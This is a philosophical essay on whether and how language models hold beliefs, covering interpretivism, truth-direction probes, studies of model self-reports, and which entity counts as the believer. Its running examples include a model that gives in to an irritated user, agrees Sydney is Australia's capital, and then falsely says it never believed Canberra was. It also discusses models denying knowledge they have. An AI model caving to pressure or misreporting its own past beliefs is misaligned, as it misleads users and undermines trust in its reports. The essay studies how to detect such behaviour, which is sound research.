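A common objection to interpretivism is that two interpretations might fit all the behaviour equally well but disagree about what the subject believes. One interpreter says that the model believed the myth and now misreports what it believed. Another says that the model disbelieved the myth, repeated it to please the user, and now reports this correctly. If nothing in the model's behaviour favours either interpretation, interpretivists seem unable to say which is right.

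McCarthy expected such ties to be rare. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram, a message in a secret code. We never prove that our solution is the only one, but we almost never find a second one unless the cryptogram is very short. He added that if ties were common, we would notice them when we ascribe beliefs to people we know.

The comparison shows why the Great Wall exchange is puzzling. A conversation of four messages is like a very short cryptogram, which can be read in many ways. An investigator who restarts the model and tries other questions is in effect making the cryptogram longer, and this will rule out many of the rival interpretations.

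Some rival interpretations are harder to rule out. One can always suggest that a language model doesn't believe p but is playing a character who does, since whatever the model does next, the character would have done too. The two interpretations make different predictions if the performer would sometimes behave differently from the character. If it never would, assuming a performer adds no predictions, so by McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions we should leave it out.

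Suppose two interpretations are still tied after every test. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. This is convincing for the ketch and the yawl, where we can trade a difference in belief for a difference in meaning. It is less convincing when one interpretation implies that the model lied and the other doesn't. Under McCarthy's rule, a system believes p only if every reasonably good interpretation includes that belief. If some include the myth and others don't, the model didn't believe it, and "I never believed it" is true. But the model didn't disbelieve it either, so we can't conclude that it lied. Critics will find this hard to accept, because they think that either belief or disbelief must have been present inside the model, even if its behaviour could never reveal which.

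### Does the view grant beliefs too cheaply?

John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program is enough for having a mind, once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the same three beliefs. Searle thought that a theory that attributes beliefs to a thermostat must be wrong. He introduces the story as his favourite among exaggerated claims about computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

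DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* similarly argues that interpretivism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. Chalmers's more cautious talk of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that we could credit even ELIZA with quasi-desires. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, mostly turned users' statements back into questions, so it could seem to want to know more about them. Congdon feels ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree, and thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has quasi-beliefs or real ones.

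Interpretivists can answer that an interpretation must do more than fit the behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald require it to be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and to make accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts more. Attributing beliefs to ELIZA fails for a similar reason. A short list of rules explains its replies and also predicts the nonsense it produces when a sentence doesn't fit the rules. Nobody has a comparably short account of what a large language model will say.

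That reply doesn't help with a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. It would talk as well as a person, and treating it as a believer might be the best way to predict its remarks, but it seems to have no beliefs. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many conversations to store, but an objection to a definition doesn't require that anyone could. The machine is a strong objection to the claim that belief is nothing but a pattern of behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of belief, because real systems can't store every conversation and must produce their answers some other way.

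How much it matters that this view attributes beliefs so easily depends on what someone wants to know. If a programmer asks whether a model believes that a file is in a certain folder, she only needs to predict where it will look, so it is enough that the model has a quasi-belief, meaning that it behaves as if it believed this. If she accuses the model of lying, she needs evidence that it disbelieved what it said and was trying to mislead someone, which the simple kind of belief attributed to a thermostat could not provide.

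### What the pattern shows in the four cases

In the case of the pressured answer, the model named Canberra unprompted and defended the answer when first challenged, so the best interpretation is that it believed Canberra was the capital. Its later agreement on Sydney could be a change of mind or a way of placating the user. We could find out which by asking it to book a hotel near the Australian parliament. If it still chooses one in Canberra, it probably only said that it agreed. Its claim that it never believed Canberra was the capital carries little weight, because a model trying to placate the user would say this whether or not it was true.

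The principle of charity is most useful in the case of the two names. If an interpreter assumes the model believed "Okafor" and "Mensah" were the same person, she has to attribute an obvious contradiction to it. If she assumes it believed they were two people, its answers are consistent and she can predict which information it will use under each name. Accepting the model's later statement that it thought they were different women improves the interpretation further, so she should accept it.

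Text that a developer inserts is not the model's behaviour, but the model's response to that text is. To find out what the model believed before the insertion, we can remove the text and ask the question again. If the model then consistently rejects the claim, "I never believed that" is true, whatever led the model to say it. If the model instead keeps the inserted claim, defends it and builds further answers on it, we should say that the model has come to believe the claim, much as a person can come to believe a forged entry in her diary.

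The role-play case depends on how the model behaves outside the role. Suppose it talks about the aether as real while playing Darwin, but when a student breaks in with a real exam question, it tells her there is no such thing. The best interpretation is that it never believed in the aether and knew what someone in 1882 would say. If it gives the student Darwin's answer, it may have come to believe in the aether, be somewhere in between, or still be acting because it didn't notice that she had stopped playing. An interpreter who treats the whole conversation as the behaviour of one subject may find that subject badly inconsistent, but separating Darwin from the assistant may yield two fairly consistent subjects. The principle of charity favours the second interpretation, though McCarthy's preference for economy counts against adding a believer whenever a model contradicts itself.

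## The view that internal representations settle it

Two interpretations can fit everything a model does and still differ on whether it lied. Anyone who thinks one of them must be right will want to look inside the network. On this view, the model believed the myth about the Great Wall if, when it answered, it had an internal state that represented the myth as true and helped produce the answer. If that state represented the myth as false, the model gave an answer it disbelieved, regardless of its later self-reports.

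In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein give practical reasons for looking inside a model to find out what it believes. Economists learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. But researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them, and reset the model whenever they like.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a network trained to predict text may keep track of what is true because this helps it predict. They are replying to the common objection that such a system has no use for truth, which they say confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection likewise favored our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people track the truth in many areas as a by-product.

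### How a probe works

A network processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, researchers feed the network many statements they know are true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They record the activations at the final full stop, where the network can draw on the whole sentence. They then train a small classifier to predict the true/false labels from the activations alone, and test it on statements it hasn't seen.

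Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard kind of probe:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, with h − μ = (1.5, 0.5) and w = (2, −1). The weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but w still defines a single direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

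A probe reading of 0.92 means that the activations resemble those for statements the researchers labelled true, not that the model is 92% confident. The model may not even use the information the probe found.

The probe may also have learned to detect something other than truth. Most true statements in a training set are also things people commonly say. A probe that detected how common a statement is would give the Great Wall myth a high reading even if the network represented it as false. Researchers can reduce this risk by including popular myths and little-known truths in the training set.

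### Why two early methods failed

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and achieved high accuracy. The statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is close to guessing. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

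Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a method that needs no labels. They looked for a way to read probabilities from the activations so that those of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should when one is true and the other false. Researchers can therefore use questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, because they know the number must be either even or odd. But many properties besides truth behave this way. If most Westerners believe a statement, they generally don't believe its negation, so a probe could pass the test by tracking popular opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also gave unstable results on sentences reworded with negations.

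Later work has partly explained the trouble with negation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. Whether a statement is true and whether it contains "not" seem to be mixed together in the early layers, so a probe can fail because researchers put it in the wrong layer.

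*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and suggested that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical changes but less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions. Poulis and colleagues' own probes worked best on recalled facts and got worse when the model had to count or calculate. The directions they found also changed when they told the model to judge whether statements were correct. The capital of Australia is a recalled fact, so the pressured answer is about as easy a case as a probe could have.

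### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards. We can apply these standards to the model that says Canberra is the capital of Australia and then agrees that it is Sydney.

**Accuracy** requires the state to be mostly right about things we expect the model to know. A probe should therefore give correct readings for other capitals, including when a user angrily insists on the wrong one. If it fails in those conversations, a low reading for Canberra after the user complains is weak evidence about what the model believes.

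**Coherence** requires the probe's readings to be consistent with each other. A high reading for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" should come with a low one for "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" and a high one for "Australia's capital is Canberra". The readings should also be consistent for combined claims, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is the capital of France". If the model gives in and the probe then gives high readings for both Canberra and Sydney, we haven't shown that it believes either.

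**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across topics. For the pressured answer, it should also work throughout the conversation. If the direction that meant "true" at the start means something else after ten angry messages, we can't compare the two readings.

**Use** requires the state to guide what the model does, in the way a belief would. Researchers can test this by pushing the activations towards "false" and checking whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on the fact, such as planning a visit to the Australian parliament. A model can pass this test without saying what it believes, since true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that nobody has a comprehensive test for use, because we don't know how a model's beliefs combine with everything else that shapes its output.

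A probe that met these standards could show whether the model changed its belief when it agreed that the capital was Sydney. If the reading for Canberra stayed high, the model had only given in to the user. If that reading fell while the reading for Sydney rose, the user had persuaded it. Either way, the model's claim that it never believed the answer was Canberra would be true only if the state behind its first answer had not represented Canberra as the capital.

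The standards apply to beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that we might reasonably expect some stability within a conversation, but they leave open what kind. This matters for the pressured answer because assessing it requires comparing two moments.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested how stable such readings are, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes/no questions with known answers. Some of the training prompts told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer wrongly, so that the probe wouldn't just learn to predict the model's reply. They then fed the model existing conversations. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in another it praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. For each set of questions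 they calculated

margin = Σ [reading for the factual answer − reading for the other answer].

The margin for basic science questions stayed positive throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, so the probe now placed the wrong answers on the factual side. The model may have changed its beliefs, or the direction may have come to track what is true for the character in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues say their results are consistent with the model playing a role. Checking the probe on ordinary facts wouldn't show which had happened, because those readings hardly changed. When the model changes its answer under pressure, a probe reading that moves from Canberra to Sydney is therefore weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems.

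### A log of the model's thoughts

A probe tests for one thing at a time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the more ambitious project of explaining what an AI system does by working out its attitudes to propositions. This takes more than knowing which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system believes a proposition, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

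The goal of the project is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges, with a credence of 0.8, that moving a piece to f8 will do it. It adopts that move as a goal and then makes it. A fuller log would also record the system's reasons. Here is an invented log for the pressured answer:

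| Point in the conversation | Logged attitudes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Judges that Canberra is the capital (credence 0.97) | Names Canberra |
| After the irritated message | Judges that Canberra is the capital (0.95). Has the goal of calming the user | Agrees on Sydney |
| When pressed about its belief | Judges that Canberra is the capital (0.95). Has the goal of avoiding further argument | Says it never believed the answer was Canberra |

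This log would contradict the model's last statement without relying on anything the model said about itself. The log could also be made later, because an investigator with the same version of the model and the full transcript, including any hidden instructions, could recompute the activations behind an earlier answer.

A missing log entry would be harder to interpret. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time, from dispositional ones, which are stored but inactive. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even while you are asleep. In a network, activations hold the occurrent attitudes and weights hold the dispositional ones. If the log contains no judgement about the Wall from when the model repeated the myth, the model may still have had a stored belief that it didn't use, just as people can truthfully say, "I knew that was wrong, but I wasn't thinking."

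When Chalmers wrote, he expected thought logging to take decades. To use ordinary probes, researchers must know the right answers in advance and choose which propositions to look for. Jiahai Feng and colleagues had made some progress in 2024 by training separate probes for names and countries, and another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, these could recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a short story. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of simpler features, don't need a list of propositions, but they mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The reasoning that some models write out before answering already comes in sentences, but it often misdescribes what led to the answer.

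### Do models believe their denials of sentience?

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, compared what models say about themselves with what probes find, to test whether models that deny being sentient believe the denial. Their first version covered small models, and a July 2026 revision covers eight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They don't try to settle whether the models really are sentient.

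They wrote roughly 50 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with versions about humans and about language models in general, and negated each one. To read the models' beliefs, they trained probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises.

A probe trained only on honest answers might learn to predict what the model will say. Kaiser and Enderby tried to prevent this by repeating the training questions with instructions to always answer yes or always answer no. They also added 100 questions about whether the model knows things that developers train it not to share, such as how to make illegal drugs, and assumed that the true answer was yes.

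The table shows the average probability of "yes" on the general questions. Models with a reasoning mode had it turned off. The probe columns come from logistic regression, the kind of probe described above.

| Model | Humans are sentient: model's answer | Humans: probe | "You" are sentient: model's answer | "You": probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
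| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The probe readings mostly agree with the answers, so Kaiser and Enderby conclude they have no reliable evidence that the denials are untruthful. When they told Qwen3 32B to always say yes, it claimed to be sentient with near certainty, but the probe reading stayed below 0.25. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe had been trained on prompts with the same instruction. In a harder test, they asked new questions about fraud and cybersecurity, and the model denied having this knowledge. The probe readings were close to 1, which suggests that the denials were false. But the training set contained similar denials about drugs and weapons, all labelled as false, so the probe might partly have learned that the correct answer to questions of this form is yes.

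Two other kinds of probe did worse. When the model was instructed to always say yes, one probe's reading rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, following the model's answer. Both also gave readings below 0.5 for claims that the model is *not* sentient, which on its own might suggest that the model doesn't fully believe its denials. Kaiser and Enderby reasonably treat these probes as less reliable, but their main result then depends on which probe we trust.

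The models also seem to have misunderstood some questions. The smallest Llama model gave a probability of only about 0.30 that humans are conscious, and when asked about senses such as sight, models often took "you" to mean the user. The study is fairly good evidence that these models weren't lying when they denied being sentient. But the researchers asked their questions at the start of a conversation, and about the present, so the study doesn't test whether a model is truthful when it says, late in a conversation, that it never believed something.

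### Do internal beliefs guide answers?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, examined something closer to the pressured answer. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions that the models could normally answer, often after a false claim, as in "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" (The correct answer is Paris.) The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer.

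The researchers didn't train a probe. They copied an internal state from the model's reasoning into a separate run of the same model, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. They repeated this across many layers and positions, and defined an answer's belief dominance (BD) as the share of states in which it was present. They then compared the two answers:

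difference = BD(correct answer) − BD(false answer)

The median difference was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama when the prompt contained no false claim. When the prompt asserted a false answer, these fell to −0.35 and 0.21, so Gemma's internal states now favoured the user's claim, while Llama's still favoured the truth. Mentioning the false answer in an unrelated sentence had much less effect, leaving differences of 0.34 and 0.49, so the presence of the word doesn't explain most of the change.

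To test whether these states affected the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the answer that a model hadn't chosen. The model's preference shifted from its original answer toward this one in roughly 67% to 85% of cases, including tests on pronoun puzzles. They counted any such shift as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same.

The researchers also tested whether models could monitor these states. The models saw 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to an answer's dominance, with no explanation of the numbers, and then labelled new ones. On factual questions they were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Llama was close to chance on the pronoun puzzles. When the researchers inserted the false answer into Gemma's internal state without changing the text, the share of "high" labels it gave that answer rose from 17% to 47%. This is modest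 evidence that a model can report something about its current state, although the models needed labelled examples to do so.

The main weakness of this view is that it infers a belief from an active concept. A state from which we can decode "London" need not represent Auriol as having worked there. The concept would also be active in a model that spent several sentences explaining why the user was wrong about London. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces the effect of passing mentions, but the model could still be dwelling on a claim it rejects. And a model that has decided to go along with the user may use "London" to choose its answer without believing that Auriol worked there.

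### Must behaviour validate the reading?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, turn this last possibility into a general objection. They argue that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs because the methods don't rule out states similar to belief. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister can accept that her client is innocent, and plan her case around it, without believing it.

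An accepted claim can guide behaviour, apply across many subjects and fit with other accepted claims, so it might meet most of the four standards. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while what we accept depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede say that to tell belief from acceptance, we have to watch how the system behaves as the evidence and the stakes change. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover flight.

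The best reply is that researchers need behaviour to validate a probe, but not to confirm every reading. Similarly, we check a thermometer in freezing or boiling water and then use it when we don't know the temperature. The standard of use already requires a connection with behaviour. Researchers could also combine the two methods by taking readings while varying the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede say only that designing the right data for this is a research task in itself. They also acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and in those cases an internal reading would be especially useful.

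This reply works only if we use the probe in conditions similar enough to those in which we tested it. The results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a truth direction, unlike a thermometer's scale, might change when the conversation turns to consciousness. So Friedman and Duede are right that an internal reading can't settle a dispute alone. But they haven't shown that we would do better without one, since we can't always tell from behaviour whether the model believed the answer "Sydney" or only accepted it.

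### Whose terms does a probe use?

Researchers choose a probe's labels, and whether the model represents things in the same terms is an empirical question. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a network to predict moves in Othello from lists of moves, then used probes to find out how it represented the board. Friedman and Duede note that the results were very different when researchers labelled the pieces "black" and "white" than when they used "mine" and "yours". A spectator would naturally describe the pieces by colour, but knowing which ones belong to the player whose turn it is may be more useful for predicting the next move.

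Similar problems arise for beliefs about the world. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This kind of method also treated "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which recalls Pierre and his two names for London. "The model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is a convenient summary of the edit, but it implies a more unified belief than the model seems to have had.

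David Lewis wanted an interpreter to describe a person's beliefs both in the person's own language and in ours. A thought log would need both kinds of entry. We would use the entry in our words to judge what the model got right or wrong, and the entry in the model's terms to help predict what it will infer. If two sets of labels fit the activations equally well, we should prefer the set that better predicts what happens when we change the activations.

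### What to look for in the four cases

In the **pressured answer**, an investigator would use a probe to take readings for Canberra and Sydney at the first answer and again after the model gives in. If the probe still works when users are angry, high readings for Canberra both times would be good evidence that the model only pretended to agree. A shift to Sydney would be harder to interpret, because the model might have been persuaded or might have accepted Sydney to avoid conflict. In either case, a high reading for Canberra at the first answer counts against the claim that the model never believed Canberra was the capital.

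In the case of **the two names**, we would expect a high reading for "Mensah approved the payment" and a low one for "Okafor approved the payment" until the model learns that they are the same woman. The model's state would still be coherent, since it had no reason to connect the names. The difference in readings would support its later statement that it thought the names belonged to two people. We can't tell from the readings which woman the files were about, so the de re report still needs evidence from outside the network.

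For the **inserted answer**, the reading has to come from before the insertion. The activations for the inserted sentence show how the network represents the claim, but they can't meet the standard of use because no state of the model produced that sentence. If the model represented the claim as false when it had seen only the question, "I never believed that" is true of that moment, though it might not be true of what came afterwards. Lampinen and colleagues found that readings changed in much the same way whether Gemma had taken part in a conversation or they had given it one from another source.

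If a well-tested probe shows that the model represents the aether as unreal throughout the role-play, the model probably never believed in the aether, even though it said, as Darwin, that the aether exists. If the probe's reading changes during the role-play, the model may have changed its mind, or the probe may now be tracking what Darwin would consider true. Lampinen and colleagues found that representations changed much less when the text was clearly framed as a science-fiction story than when it was a conversation, so how the user sets up the role may matter. A better test would give the model a real physics problem while it is still in the role and check whether altering the internal state that represents the aether changes its solution.

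## The views that there are several believers, or none

A conflict between a model's later report and its earlier answer is troubling only if the same believer was behind both. When two witnesses disagree about the colour of a car, neither has contradicted herself. We can nearly always assume that one person's statements come from one believer, but for a chat model this depends on what we count as the believer, and some philosophers think that nothing qualifies.

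### Which thing gave the answer?

One candidate for the believer is the weights, which every user of the model shares. Another is a running instance of the model. A hardware instance is a particular machine running the model, and a virtual instance is the model running in one conversation, whichever machines run it. A third candidate is a thread, which is one conversation with its accumulated context and can continue even if the service changes models partway through. A fourth is a character, which is a set of traits and opinions that the model acts out, such as Darwin's or the helpful assistant's. The table shows whether each candidate would be the author of both the first answer and the later report.

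| Candidate | Ordinary conversation | The service changes models in between | The model changes roles in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same author | Different authors | Same author |
| Hardware instance | Often different authors | Usually different authors | Often different authors |
| Virtual instance | Same author | Different authors | Same author |
| Thread | Same author | Same author | Same author |
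| Character | Same author | Same author, if the new model keeps the character going | Different authors |

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's argument that we are talking to threads. He looks for something that receives the messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has fairly coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. The weights don't qualify because they define an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Hardware doesn't qualify because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, while each machine handles many other conversations. A virtual instance fits better, but it ends if the service passes the conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model.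 A thread continues through the switch because it is a series of instances, each taking over the context from the one before.

Chalmers draws a parallel with the TV series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. One body then has two streams of memory, much as one set of weights serves many threads.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because of the information the network carries from one token to the next. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line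 began and steered the model towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

If a different model takes over after "His hunger", it has only the transcript to work from, and it may plan another ending, such as "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models involves two minds, one after the other. They accept that a single instance may continue when the same model moves to another machine, because the model can recompute the numbers from the first machine almost exactly.

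This seems the better account of belief. The second model receives what the first one said but not the states that led the first to say it, so treating the thread as one believer doesn't establish whether anything in the second model ever represented the Great Wall as visible. It still makes sense to treat the thread as a unit when holding a service to what it said earlier.

We can't find out how many believers there are by asking the model what it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports training models to take "I" to mean their weights, the current instance, the whole model family, a goal or a preference, and teaching them which changes each of these survives. When a model trained this way answers "Was that you?", it gives the answer its trainers chose.

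### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that characters can be believers. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who concludes that a chatbot's lasting personality is an illusion because each step is processed separately.

The argument begins with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, and each predicts the other's moves by asking what that character wants. We need to count only two minds, not four, because we can predict what the Queen and Cadenza will do from what Roberta and Callum believe about them. We can also predict what happens when the players drop their roles to argue about the rules, which we couldn't do from the characters' beliefs.

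Keeling and Street argue that a chat has no counterpart to Roberta. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and outside the chat format a model shows no unified psychology. But the user is not imagining everything, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Two users who predict whether an assistant will refuse a request can find out who was right, whereas two castaways who separately tried to predict Wilson's opinions would have no reason to agree, since the ball does nothing that could correct them. The character's beliefs and desires are therefore what Dennett called a real pattern, because attributing them lets us predict the conversation far more efficiently than a description of the hardware would. An interpretivist would count this as enough for the character to have a mind.

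On this view, the character exists in the conversation rather than inside any one model, so it can survive a change of model. Keeling and Street compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill one after another. The character's later states have to build on its earlier ones, as when an assistant apologises profusely for being condescending because the user complained about it earlier. The same character can persist through a gradual drift in personality, but after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its usual restraints), a new character may have replaced it.

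Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence for characters in models' internal activations. Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions as each of 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among these averages, although the activations have thousands of dimensions. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. Researchers could use such measurements to check whether the character had changed between two answers, without relying on what the answers said.

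The comparison with Roberta also limits how many believers we should count. An assistant asked to play Darwin will usually drop the role if the user needs help with an exam. The assistant is to Darwin as Roberta is to the Queen. If we attribute beliefs to the assistant, including beliefs about what Darwin thought, we can predict what it says both in and out of the role. We have a reason to count Darwin as a separate believer only if those predictions fail.

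### A guessing game with no hidden object

*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, gives a more deflationary account of characters. It describes a chatbot as playing a character without literally having the character's beliefs, and illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions. The user asks the model to think of an object without revealing it, and the model says that it has. It then answers her questions, and when she gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if she regenerates this last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

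A person who played like this would be cheating. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model does not choose an object at the start, when many are possible. Each answer rules some out, and the model settles on one only when it generates the final reply. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the possible continuations of a text as a tree, in which sampling commits the text to one branch.

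"I was thinking of a pencil" is a retrospective report about the start of the game. It is false, but the user can't refute it because it fits the whole transcript. "I never believed that the Wall was visible" could also fit the transcript and be just as unreliable.

Shanahan and colleagues also suggest an alternative to saying "the model believed it". Suppose a model trained on data from 2021 names France as the world football champions, although Argentina won in 2022. They describe the model as playing a truthful character with outdated information, and deny that it literally believes the claim. They distinguish this from making something up and from playing a deceptive character, such as a car dealer who quotes inflated prices although the model's weights store the true ones.

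An investigator could apply these distinctions to the Great Wall example by asking the question many times under different instructions. A stored error should recur, an invented answer should vary, and a deceptive answer should disappear when the model has no reason to deceive. Avoiding the word "believe" leaves the question largely the same, since an interpretivist would run the same tests to find out what the model believed.

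### Do models keep a hidden choice?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had several models from 2024 and 2025 play a similar game. Each model secretly chose one of ten numbers or one of ten entities, and another model asked it yes/no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy what it had chosen, then continued the original without that question. The table shows how often the model named a different number or entity from the turn before, and the share of games in which a judging model found contradictions in the public answers.

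| Model | Changes of target: numbers | Changes of target: entities | Games with contradictions: numbers | Games with contradictions: entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% | 43% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% | 81% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 27% | 29% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% | 0% | 3% |
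| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 33% | 0% | 2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named a different number after every turn, yet the judge found no contradictions in its public answers. We would expect this if it had never chosen a number and was only keeping its answers consistent. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero when reasoning was off, so the changes came mostly from the growing transcript rather than from chance.

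Luo and colleagues call these answers the model's internal beliefs, but they obtained them by asking the model. A model that had a fixed choice and reported it badly could produce the same figures. Their training experiment also shows that steadier reports don't guarantee a steady choice. Qwen 2.5 14B originally changed its reported number on 37% of turns. Training that penalised it for departing from its first report reduced this to 14%, but the judge found contradictions in every game before and after training.

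*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test in which the model doesn't have to name its choice. The model agrees to think of a whole number from 1 to n. In separate copies of the conversation, researchers then ask whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. An honest player with one fixed number would say yes in exactly one copy. Even if we don't know which number the player has, the probabilities should satisfy

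P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to n) = 1.

Suppose n is 10 and the model has no number. Each guess is probably wrong, so a model that always gives the more likely answer will say no to all ten, and the total will be 0. A total far from 1 shows that the model either has no fixed number or is lying about it. But a total of 1 doesn't prove that it has a fixed number, because a model with no number that said yes to each guess with 10% probability would also pass.

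*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses a similar method, asking in copies of a Hangman game whether different candidates are the secret word. It argues that models need a private working memory for such tasks, where they can write the word down without the player seeing it. A reasoning model can write its choice in its reasoning, but loses it if the service removes that text before the next turn.

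Despite these failures, a network can keep an unspoken choice, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit". The failures also provide little evidence about factual beliefs. A model has to choose a secret number during the conversation, but its weights already store the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, so every copy can give the same answer without remembering a choice.

### The case that there is nothing to ascribe

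Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urges caution about saying that models know, believe or think anything. A model without the software around it may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan denies that this amounts to knowing where Burundi is. He thinks a believer must be able to check its beliefs against the world and update them on the evidence.

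On this view, we should say only that, given how people write, the model's answer was likely to follow the question and its later denial was likely to follow the longer conversation, not that the model believed the myth about the Great Wall. Both claims can be true, so there is no conflict. This argument is strongest against attributing beliefs to a bare model. Many current assistants search the web, run code and revise their answers in response, which partly meets Shanahan's requirement.

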